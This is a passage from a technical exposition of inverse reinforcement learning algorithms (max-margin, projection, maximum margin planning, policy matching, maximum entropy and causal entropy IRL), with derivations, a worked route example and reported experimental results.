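Suppose the one-cell and two-cell routes each have their own reward parameter, so that the expert's feature expectations are $(0.2, 0.1)$, the shares of trips on those routes. If the first policy always takes the two-cell route, then $\bar\mu = (0, 1)$ and $\theta = (0.2, -0.9)$. The best policy for this reward always takes the one-cell route, at $(1, 0)$. The nearest point to the expert on the line between the two policies is $(0.55, 0.45)$, so the next reward is $(-0.35, -0.35)$, and the best policy now avoids the grass. Projecting again gives about $(0.17, 0.14)$, only 0.05 from the expert, and the next reward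 is roughly $(0.03, -0.04)$. The reward for the one-cell route has gone from positive to negative and back, while the reward vector as a whole has shrunk towards zero. This happens because the parameters measure the remaining gap between the expert's feature expectations and the mixture's, rather than what the expert wants.

### What close feature expectations guarantee

Although the reward keeps changing, the algorithm can promise something about performance. Let the expert's true reward be $\theta_*^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a policy with $\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Then

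$$\big|\theta_*^\top\mu(\tilde\pi) - \theta_*^\top\mu_E\big| = \big|\theta_*^\top\big(\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\big)\big| \le \|\theta_*\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of a vector is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. So the learner's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's under any true reward in the family. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

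For $k$ features with values between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. The proof follows the geometry of the projection. The new policy is the best one for $\theta = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, so it lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does, and the line to it must pass closer to the expert than $\bar\mu$ was. As long as the distance is more than $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$.

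A second theorem covers the error from estimating $\mu_E$ with a finite number of demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert if the number of demonstrations is at least

$$m = \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

This bound is conservative. With 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of one tenth of the largest possible return, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations.

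### Why the guarantee covers a set of policies

When the max-margin algorithm stops, for every permitted reward, at least one policy on the list scores no more than $\varepsilon$ below the expert. Which policy that is depends on the reward, and the true reward is unknown.

The route problem with a single grass parameter shows this. If the first policy takes the two-cell route, step 2 chooses $\theta = -1$ and the solver returns the grass-free route. The expert's grass count of 0.4 now lies between the two policies' counts of 2 and 0. A negative $\theta$ gives the grass-free policy a higher reward than the expert, and a positive $\theta$ does the same for the two-cell policy, so the largest margin step 2 can find is zero, at $\theta = 0$. The algorithm stops with two policies and a final reward that is zero everywhere. The guarantee holds because one of the two policies is at least as good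 as the expert whatever the sign of the true $\theta$, but the algorithm does not identify which.

Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to get a single policy from the list. A person can inspect the candidates and choose one, and a result from geometry limits the number worth inspecting to $k+1$. Alternatively, a further quadratic program finds the mixture of candidates whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. The agent then draws one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. In the route problem, the mixture takes the two-cell route 20% of the time and the grass-free route 80% of the time, the same proportions as in the cycle above. It averages 0.4 grass cells per trip but never takes the one-cell route, which the expert chose twice in ten trips.

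### The gridworld and the five drivers

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithms on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, used one feature per region and gave a few regions a positive reward. The max-margin and projection versions converged at similar speeds, with projection slightly ahead. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other methods never reached the expert's level because they learned a single rule of action for each region of 256 cells, which was too crude. The comparison slightly favours IRL because it uses the score of the best policy in the returned set, and identifying that policy requires knowing the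 true reward.

The second test was a simulated motorway on which the learner's car travelled faster than all the others. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The 15 features covered the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers looked through the policies and picked one for each style.

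The selected policies resembled the demonstrations. The nasty demonstrator was in collision about 12% of the time and the learner about 13%, although the learner spent 58% of its time in the right lane and the demonstrator 47%. The weight on collisions was $-0.08$ for the nice style, $+0.23$ for the nasty one, and almost zero for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars. These reward weights looked sensible, but the theory gives no guarantees about them. There was also no true reward against which to measure performance, so the evidence consists of similar feature totals and a judgement by eye.

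### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich changed the objective instead in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). They wanted outdoor robots to learn how to plan routes from example paths, often from several maps with different starts and goals. A planner uses the cost of each map cell to choose a path, but engineers usually had to set these costs by hand and adjust them until the robot behaved well.

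Their method asks for more than a reward under which the demonstrated path is best. The path has to win by a margin, and the margin grows with how wrong the alternative is. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be a loss that measures how far policy $\pi$ departs from demonstration $i$, for example the number of cells it visits that the teacher didn't. The structured margin condition is

$$\theta^\top\mu_i^{\text{demo}} \;\ge\; \theta^\top\mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi) \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

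A path that strays by one cell need only be slightly worse than the demonstration, while a path through a building on the other side of the map must be much worse. Real demonstrations rarely satisfy all these conditions, so the method penalises violations. In the simpler form that Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) give in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, the objective is to minimise

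$$c(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_\pi\big(\theta^\top\mu_i(\pi) + L_i(\pi)\big) - \theta^\top\mu_i^{\text{demo}}\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method prefers small weights.

The maximum inside the brackets can be computed with the usual planner, even though it ranges over all policies. The loss, like the return, is a sum over state-action pairs, so one can add each pair's loss to its reward before planning, which is called loss-augmented planning. The added loss makes pairs off the demonstrated path more attractive, so if the planner still chooses that path, the original reward must favour it by a margin.

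The objective has kinks wherever the best plan changes, and an ordinary gradient doesn't exist there. A subgradient takes its place: the slope of any straight line (or plane) that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. The feature totals of the loss-augmented plan supply one. If $\pi_i^+$ is that plan for demonstration $i$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\left[\lambda\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mu_i(\pi_i^+) - \mu_i^{\text{demo}}\big)\right].$$

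The route problem also used the difference in feature totals, but here the learner's total comes from a plan made under a deliberately distorted reward.

Suppose the loss in the route problem is 1 for any route other than the demonstrated one, and $\lambda$ is left out. At $\theta = -0.5$, when the demonstration is grass-free, the scores are 0 for the grass-free route, $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ for the one-cell route and $-1 + 1 = 0$ for the two-cell route. The planner picks the one-cell route, which has one more grass cell than the demonstration. For the other three demonstrations it picks the grass-free route, which has one fewer grass cell in two cases and two fewer in the third. On average, the planner's routes have $0.7 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.3$ more grass cells than the demonstrations, so the update lowers $\theta$. Below $-1$, the grass-free demonstrations have their full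 margin and no longer affect the update, and the other three raise $\theta$. The objective reaches its minimum of 0.7 at $\theta = -1$, compared with 1 at $\theta = 0$.

The margin has removed the useless solution, but the learner still avoids grass on every trip. Ratliff and colleagues accept this. They aim to imitate the demonstrated behaviour and don't claim that an underlying reward exists. They regard matching feature expectations as a strong requirement, because it would make the learner nearly as good as the expert under every linear reward at once.

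A subgradient step can increase the objective, so the method fixes its step sizes in advance. A small constant step approaches the minimum quickly but is only guaranteed to get within a certain distance of it. Steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the iteration number, converge to the minimum, but more slowly.

In one experiment, the robot's features came from the colours in a satellite image. A single example path along a road taught the planner to follow roads in a different part of the image, and one through woodland taught it to stay among the trees. In another experiment, which used laser data from a helicopter, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move directly. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the training examples poorly, as one would expect if errors compound. Hand-labelled costs also gave worse paths than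 maximum margin planning, even though the person labelling them had already seen that method's cost maps.

The loss term seems to matter in practice. Without it and the penalty on large weights, the update becomes that of the perceptron, an old algorithm for training classifiers. This is the same rule that cycles in the route problem. Ratliff and colleagues compared the perceptron with the structured margin on recognising handwritten words. The perceptron soon overfitted its 600 training examples, and the structured margin made noticeably fewer errors on new ones. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) later extended maximum margin planning with functional gradients, which are covered in the section on how the reward is written.

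### Matching the expert's actions

The remaining approach grew out of an objection to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, a paper from 2007, point out that the guarantee depends on the units of the features. If a designer records grass in hundreds of cells instead of single cells, a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the new unit is a gap of $100\,\varepsilon$ cells, and the same true reward needs a weight a hundred times larger, which may exceed the limit on $\theta_*$. The theorem is correct under its assumptions, but a designer who doesn't know the true weights can't check that the feature scales suit them.

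Their method, policy matching, measures the mismatch in actions. With $\hat d_E(s)$ for the share of the expert's time spent in state $s$ and $\hat\pi_E$ for the action frequencies in the demonstrations, it minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} \hat d_E(s)\,\big(\pi_\theta(a|s) - \hat\pi_E(a|s)\big)^2.$$

Behavioural cloning could use the same loss, but here the policy has to come from planning under a reward.

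To give the loss a slope to follow, Neu and Szepesvári plan as if the agent were strictly optimal, then make only the final choice noisy:

$$\pi_\theta(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*_\theta(s,b)\big)}.$$

In this formula, a larger $\beta$ makes the policy closer to optimal. The formula resembles the one for the soft-optimal policy, but $Q^*_\theta$ comes from the ordinary Bellman equation with a hard maximum, so it is computed without accounting for the noise in later choices.

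The hard maximum leaves kinks in $Q^*_\theta$. In the route problem, the value of going "long" at A is $\max(\theta, 0)$, which is flat for negative $\theta$ and rises for positive $\theta$. The proof that the method still has a usable gradient tracks value iteration. If the rewards change at a bounded rate with $\theta$, so does every sweep's estimate and therefore $Q^*_\theta$ itself, and a function like that has a gradient at almost every point. At each sweep, a subgradient of whichever action attains the maximum is also a subgradient of the maximum. Carrying these through to the limit gives a Bellman-like equation for the gradient:

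$$\nabla_\theta Q^*_\theta(s,a) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_b \pi^*(b|s')\,\nabla_\theta Q^*_\theta(s',b),$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy for the current reward. For a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is just the feature vector, so the gradient is the expected feature total after taking action $a$ and then acting optimally. One further policy evaluation per feature is enough to compute it.

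Another difficulty is redundancy, since many values of $\theta$ can produce the same policy or nearly the same one. An ordinary gradient step measures distance in $\theta$, so it can be tiny in one direction and huge in another purely because of how the designer wrote the reward. The natural gradient measures distance by the change in the policy. If $D_\theta$ is the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to $\theta$, the update is

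$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\big(D_\theta^\top D_\theta\big)^{\dagger}\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

The dagger marks a generalised inverse, which exists even when some changes to $\theta$ don't affect the policy. If a designer multiplies the grass feature by ten, an ordinary gradient step changes the reward per cell a hundred times as much, while a natural gradient step changes it by the same amount as before.

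With $\beta = 1$, policy matching on the ten demonstrations in the route problem gives $\theta \approx -1.18$. This is a compromise between $-1.10$, which would fit the probability of "short" at A alone, and $-1.25$, which would fit the probability of "cut" at R alone. The learner then averages about 0.39 grass cells, close to the expert's 0.4, although policy matching does not explicitly optimize this average.

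Neu and Szepesvári compared the method with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm on 10-by-10 grids with five features. The average loss $J$ was 0.005 for natural gradients and 0.047 for max-margin. After a random linear transformation of the features, the losses were 0.000 and 0.070. When the researchers added heavy noise to the features, the losses were 0.016 and 0.247, and ordinary gradients also did poorly, at 0.138. Natural gradients did better than max-margin on a small sailing problem too. Measuring performance by $J$ favours policy matching, which minimises $J$, over max-margin, which isn't designed to match individual actions. But the max-margin results are also favourable to that algorithm, because they come from its best policy in 100 rounds.

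### Five updates on one task

Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote five IRL algorithms in a common form,

$$\theta_{k+1} = g\big(g^{-1}(\theta_k) + \alpha_k\Delta_k\big).$$

If $g$ leaves its input unchanged, the update adds $\alpha_k\Delta_k$ to the parameters. If $g$ is the exponential function, the update multiplies the parameters by $\exp(\alpha_k\Delta_k)$, which keeps them positive. The table also includes the perceptron, derived as a special case of maximum margin planning.

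| Method | Mismatch it reduces | $\Delta$ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Best policy's return minus expert's | $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)$ | Additive |
| Multiplicative weights | The same, with positive $\theta$ | $\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta)$ | Multiplicative |
| Projection | Distance between feature expectations | $b\,[\mu_E - \mu(\pi_\theta) - \theta]$, with $b$ from the projection | Additive |
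| Maximum margin planning | Return difference with a loss-scaled margin | $\mu_E - \mu(\pi^+_\theta) - \lambda\theta$ | Additive |
| Policy matching | Squared difference in action probabilities | $\sum_{s,a}\hat d_E(s)\,[\hat\pi_E(a \mid s) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ | Additive |
| Maximum entropy | Negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations | $\mu_E$ minus the average features over a distribution of paths | Additive |

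Most rows contain the expert's features minus the learner's and differ mainly in which learner they use. The next section covers maximum entropy IRL, and the section on games covers multiplicative weights.

The test task was parsing, the analysis of a sentence into nested phrases. A state is a partly built tree, an action applies one grammar rule, and each rule has an unknown reward. The demonstrations were trees that linguists had drawn for articles in the *Wall Street Journal*. The grammar was simple, with 3,392 weights to learn, and the sentences had at most 15 words, but the experiments still took about 30,000 hours of processor time. The score, F1, combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that the parser finds. The baseline set each rule's weight from how often the rule occurs in the demonstrations.

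| Method | F1 on the standard test set (%) | Average F1 in cross-validation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Projection | 76.8 | – |
| Multiplicative weights | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Perceptron | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Maximum margin planning | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Policy matching | 88.0 | 88.3 |

The projection method fell below the baseline, probably because it was used without its final mixing step. The researchers needed one deterministic parser, so they used the policy for a single $\theta$, and those parameters represent only what the mixture still lacks. They chose the best parser from 100 passes using separate validation data, but the method's theory guarantees a good policy in the set only for rewards that are linear in the rule counts, which F1 is not.

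Policy matching scored highest on the standard test set, and adding a penalty on large weights raised its score to 88.6%. In cross-validation, which repeats the test on ten different splits of the data, policy matching, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy were all significantly better than the perceptron and multiplicative weights, but did not differ significantly from one another. Maximum margin planning adds a margin, policy matching makes the choice of actions noisy, and maximum entropy averages over many paths, so none of the three compares the expert with a plain best policy under the current reward.

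## Updates when the learner is assumed noisily optimal

A soft-optimal learner takes every route with some probability, so any set of demonstrations has a nonzero likelihood, which the outer update can increase. The best-known method of this kind, maximum entropy IRL, was motivated by an ambiguity in Abbeel and Ng's approach. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that many mixtures of policies share the expert's feature expectations, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing among them. In the route problem, some mixtures that average 0.4 grass cells never use one of the routes, although nothing about that average justifies excluding it.

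They solved this with the principle of maximum entropy, which Jaynes proposed in 1957. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints, because choosing any other would add a preference that the constraints don't imply.

### From feature matching to path probabilities

Suppose that every action has a certain outcome, so that the agent in effect chooses a whole path $\zeta$. Let $f(\zeta)$ be the path's feature totals and $\bar f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is

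$$\max_P \; -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f(\zeta) = \bar f, \quad \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1.$$

The standard technique is to attach a multiplier to each constraint, here a vector $\theta$ for the features and a number $\lambda$ for the total, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^\top f(\zeta) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_\theta(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f(\zeta))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} \exp(\theta^\top f(\zeta')).$$

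The multipliers are reward parameters, and $\theta^\top f(\zeta)$ is the path's return. Paths with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies a path's probability by $e$.

It remains to find the $\theta$ that satisfies the feature constraint. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration under $P_\theta$, and its gradient, are

$$L(\theta) = \theta^\top \bar f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \bar f - \sum_\zeta P_\theta(\zeta)f(\zeta).$$

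The gradient is the expert's average features minus the learner's. It is zero exactly when the two match, so the maximum-likelihood $\theta$ also solves the entropy problem. With deterministic dynamics, $L$ is concave, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a lower peak. Because the features match at the maximum, Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies to a single stochastic policy instead of a list of policies.

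In the route problem, the log-likelihood per demonstration is

$$L(\theta) = 0.4\,\theta - \log\big(1 + e^{\theta} + e^{2\theta}\big),$$

and its gradient is 0.4 minus the learner's average number of grass cells, which is the update from the worked example. $L$ is $-1.099$ at $\theta = 0$, $-0.855$ after one step, and $-0.807$ at the optimum. A model that was free to fit the three shares separately would reach $-0.802$, which makes the ten trips together only about 5% more probable. The optimum, $-0.807$, is also minus the entropy of the learner's distribution. Zeng and colleagues prove a general version of this for discounted MDPs with linear rewards, where maximum likelihood and maximum entropy are dual forms of one problem.

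Adding up $Z$ path by path would take too long, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead compute a separate $Z$ for every state. Each state's $Z$ is the exponential of its soft value, so this computation is equivalent to soft value iteration. A forward pass then carries the starting probabilities from state to state and adds up the expected visits to each.

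### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their MDP had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 turns as actions. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too roundabout, they trained on 20% of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road and the turns of each kind. Each trip had its own destination, and so its own forward problem, but all trips shared one set of weights.

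One of the rival models set the probability of each turn by applying a softmax to $Q^*$, the ordinary optimal action-values. This resembles the soft-optimal policy but has a flaw called label bias. In the route problem at $\theta = 0$, all three routes are equally good. The maximum entropy model gives each a probability of one third, but the softmax of $Q^*$ gives "short" one half, because there are two actions at A, and splits the other half between the two routes through R. A path loses probability because it passes through more junctions, so the best path is not always the most probable one.

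| Model | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips with at least 90% shared | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax of $Q^*$, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax of $Q^*$, cheapest path under its weights | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the costs at all, and maximum entropy beat the next best model by only about one percentage point. Its advantage was much larger on probabilities, where a difference of 1.06 in log probability makes a typical route almost three times as likely. That comparison is less reliable, though, because the researchers fitted the maximum entropy model to a limited class of reasonably good paths, which may have helped it by excluding bad ones. The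 paper's text and table are also inconsistent about whether the probabilities are for training or test trips.

Because the model assigns a probability to every path, not just a single best route, Ziebart and colleagues could use Bayes' theorem to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A car heading west is unlikely to be going to a destination in the east, because its route so far would be very inefficient.

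### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a path's probability depends on chance as well as choice. The 2008 paper handles this by multiplying each path's exponential weight by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

To see how this can fail, suppose that $\theta = -1$ and the robot has to choose between two tracks. One always crosses two grass cells. The other has a gate that is open half the time, and the robot crosses no grass if the gate is open and four cells if it is shut. Both tracks average two cells. But the approximation gives the first a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and the second a weight of $(1 + e^{-4})/2 = 0.509$, so the robot takes the gated track 79% of the time. According to the same distribution, the gate is open on 98% of those trips. The exponential has changed the odds of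 the gate being open, which the robot can't control, as well as the robot's choice of track.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy the method maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only the states and actions so far:

$$H(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(a_t \,|\, s_1,\dots,s_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\big].$$

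The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the only thing left to choose is the policy. With a multiplier $\theta$ on the feature constraint, the quantity to maximise is

$$H(\pi) + \theta^\top\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big).$$

For a given $\theta$, the term $\theta^\top\mu_E$ is constant, so the remaining task is to maximize expected reward plus entropy. This is the forward problem with an entropy term, and its solution is the soft-optimal policy given by the soft Bellman equations. In the gate example, both tracks have an expected reward of $-2$, so the robot takes each half the time and finds the gate open on half of its visits. When outcomes are certain, the causal and 2008 versions agree.

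The 2010 paper also gives a reason to prefer this policy as a predictor. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to each possible next action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the action that occurs. The maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case average penalty of any forecaster, where the worst case is taken over every behaviour with the expert's feature expectations in the same environment. The 2008 approximation lacks this guarantee when outcomes are random.

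In a test on a simulated helicopter, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five demonstrations of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a good hovering controller. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the imperfect flying optimal. The controller that was optimal for the cost learned by maximum causal entropy always performed at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. This is expected when costs are quadratic, because the soft-optimal policy matches the demonstrator's average cost, including the effect of the noise, and removing the noise from that policy can only lower the cost.

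### The likelihood gradient for any reward

The gradient keeps its form when the reward is not a weighted sum of features, for example when it is a neural network. For a soft-optimal learner,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a|s) = Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s')\big] - V_\theta(s).$$

If we add these terms along the expert's runs, with discounting, the expected value of each next state cancels against the value subtracted one step later. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state survive:

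$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, interpret this as a return gap, where the first term is the expert's expected return and the second is the learner's expected return plus its entropy. Raising the likelihood therefore means finding a reward under which the expert trails the learner by less.

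The first term is easy to differentiate. The second looks harder, because it depends on a policy that comes out of a planner, which may have run for hours. Let $F(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected reward plus entropy of policy $\pi$ under reward $r_\theta$, so that $\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)] = F(\pi_\theta,\theta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}F(\pi_\theta,\theta) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi_\theta}{d\theta}.$$

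But $\pi_\theta$ maximises $F$, and at a maximum a small change in the policy has no first-order effect. The last term is therefore zero, a result that economists call the envelope theorem. What is left is the derivative with the policy held fixed, and $\theta$ then appears only in the reward. This gives

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

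In the route problem, the policy's response to a small change in $\theta$ has little effect on reward plus entropy. At $\theta = -0.6$, the learner averages 0.622 grass cells. If $\theta$ rises by 0.01 and the policy stays the same, reward plus entropy rises by 0.00622. If the learner plans again for the new reward, the sum rises by 0.00625. The difference is about half a per cent of the change, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to the step in $\theta$.

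An algorithm can therefore treat the forward solver as a black box, without differentiating it. It runs the solver, runs the resulting policy, and averages the reward's gradient over the policy's behaviour.

The formula requires the learner to be exactly soft-optimal for the current reward. If the solver stops early, $\partial F/\partial\pi$ is not zero and the gradient is biased. The entropy weight in the forward problem must also match the one in the likelihood. Using a temperature of $\beta$ in both only divides the gradient by $\beta$, which a different step size can offset. But if a designer plans at one temperature and scores the demonstrations at another, $\log\pi_\theta$ no longer equals the difference between the two values, and the terms don't cancel.

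Finally, the first average must run over the expert's behaviour, and the second over the states the learner reaches from the same starting points, with the same discounting and under the real dynamics. If some of the expert's trips began at R and all of the learner's began at A, the difference in grass cells would partly reflect the starting points, and the update would wrongly adjust the reward to compensate.

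### Likelihood and return gap on finite data

There is a further catch in the cancellation. It holds on average over everything the expert might do, but a finite set of demonstrations includes some good or bad luck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out the consequences by comparing maximum likelihood with a min-max objective, which for linear rewards is

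$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_\pi\big(\theta^\top\mu(\pi) + H(\pi)\big) - \theta^\top\hat\mu_E\Big],$$

where $\hat\mu_E$ is the average over the demonstrations. This minimises the return gap directly.

The two objectives have the same solutions if the data is unlimited or if the dynamics and starting state are deterministic. Otherwise, the likelihood contains an extra term for each step, equal to the soft value of the state the expert reached minus the value expected beforehand. These terms average out over many demonstrations but not within any particular set, and they depend on $\theta$, so they affect the gradient. The familiar update, the expert's average features minus the learner's, is always an exact gradient step on the min-max objective, but it is exact for the likelihood of the recorded data only when the extra terms vanish.

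The difference also affects how hard the problem is. The min-max objective is convex for linear rewards because it is a maximum of linear functions, but the likelihood of a finite sample may not be concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a two-step example with two states, two reward parameters and a single demonstration. The negative log-likelihood is 1.29 at one parameter setting, 1.48 at another and 1.64 halfway between, so a search that only moves downhill from the second setting might not reach the first. Zeng and colleagues state that the likelihood is concave for linear rewards, but their objective averages over the expert's true distribution rather than a finite sample, so the two results are compatible.

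For the min-max objective with linear rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in $\theta$ falls as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. In the route problem, if the expert is soft-optimal, standard theory gives the estimate of $\theta$ a standard error of about 0.5 with 10 demonstrations and 0.25 with 40. An estimate of $-1.06$ from 10 demonstrations is therefore good evidence that the expert dislikes grass, but the strength of that dislike remains very uncertain.

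The theorem weights the error in each direction of $\theta$ by how strongly that direction affects behaviour, so the estimate of a parameter that hardly affects behaviour can still be far off. The learner's behaviour also improves at the $1/n$ rate, measured by the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's, minus the lowest value that any reward in the family allows. Earlier results for IRL showed this kind of excess divergence falling only as $1/\sqrt n$.

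These results require several conditions:

- The task has a fixed length, and the features are bounded.
- The entropy weight is positive and stays the same as the data grow.
- The demonstrations are independent of one another.
- Every change to $\theta$ changes the learner's behaviour, at least slightly.
- The number of demonstrations exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the entropy weight is small or when some direction of $\theta$ has little effect.
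- The algorithm finds the exact minimum.

The expert does not have to be soft-optimal for any reward in the family, and the demonstrations do not have to cover every state. If the expert is not soft-optimal for any of these rewards, the estimate converges to the best-fitting one, and more data does not remove the remaining mismatch.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that when the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, no estimator can improve on the $1/n$ rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random dynamics, maximum likelihood might use the data more efficiently, but its objective isn't concave, so nobody knows whether an algorithm can achieve this in reasonable time. The paper contains no experiments.

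Behavioural cloning can reach the same rate when a policy with few parameters describes the expert. So these results favour IRL when the expert's reward is simple and its policy is complicated, and cloning when the reverse is true.

### Noise added after planning

Some likelihood methods add the noise only after planning, as policy matching does. They compute action-values $Q_\theta$ and assume the expert chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a))$. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used maximum-likelihood IRL of this type to cluster unlabelled demonstrations by the goal behind them. Their procedure alternates between estimating which cluster each demonstration belongs to and refitting each cluster's reward.

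The gradient for a single recorded action is

$$\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a|s) = \beta\Big[\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a) - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b|s)\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,b)\Big].$$

Here the algorithm has to compute the derivative of $Q_\theta$. The recursion is the one Neu and Szepesvári derived for policy matching, with general weights $w$ in place of the optimal policy:

$$\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a) = \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_b w(b|s')\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s',b).$$

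The weights $w$ depend on how the planner turns the action-values at the next state into one number, $V(s')$.

| Value of the next state | Weight $w(b \mid s')$ |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the action-values | $\pi^*(b \mid s')$, the optimal policy |
| Average of the action-values under $\pi_\theta$ | $\pi_\theta(b \mid s')\,[1 + \beta(Q_\theta(s',b) - V(s'))]$ |
| Soft value, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \exp(\beta Q_\theta(s',b))$ | $\pi_\theta(b \mid s')$ |

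Taking an average instead of a maximum, as in the second row, removes the kinks. The weights equal the learner's action probabilities only with the soft value. In that case, the subtracted sum in the gradient is $\nabla_\theta V(s)$, the terms cancel from one step to the next, and only the difference between expert and learner remains. With either of the other two, the algorithm has to carry a derivative for every parameter through the whole recursion, which soon takes a lot of computation as the number of parameters grows.

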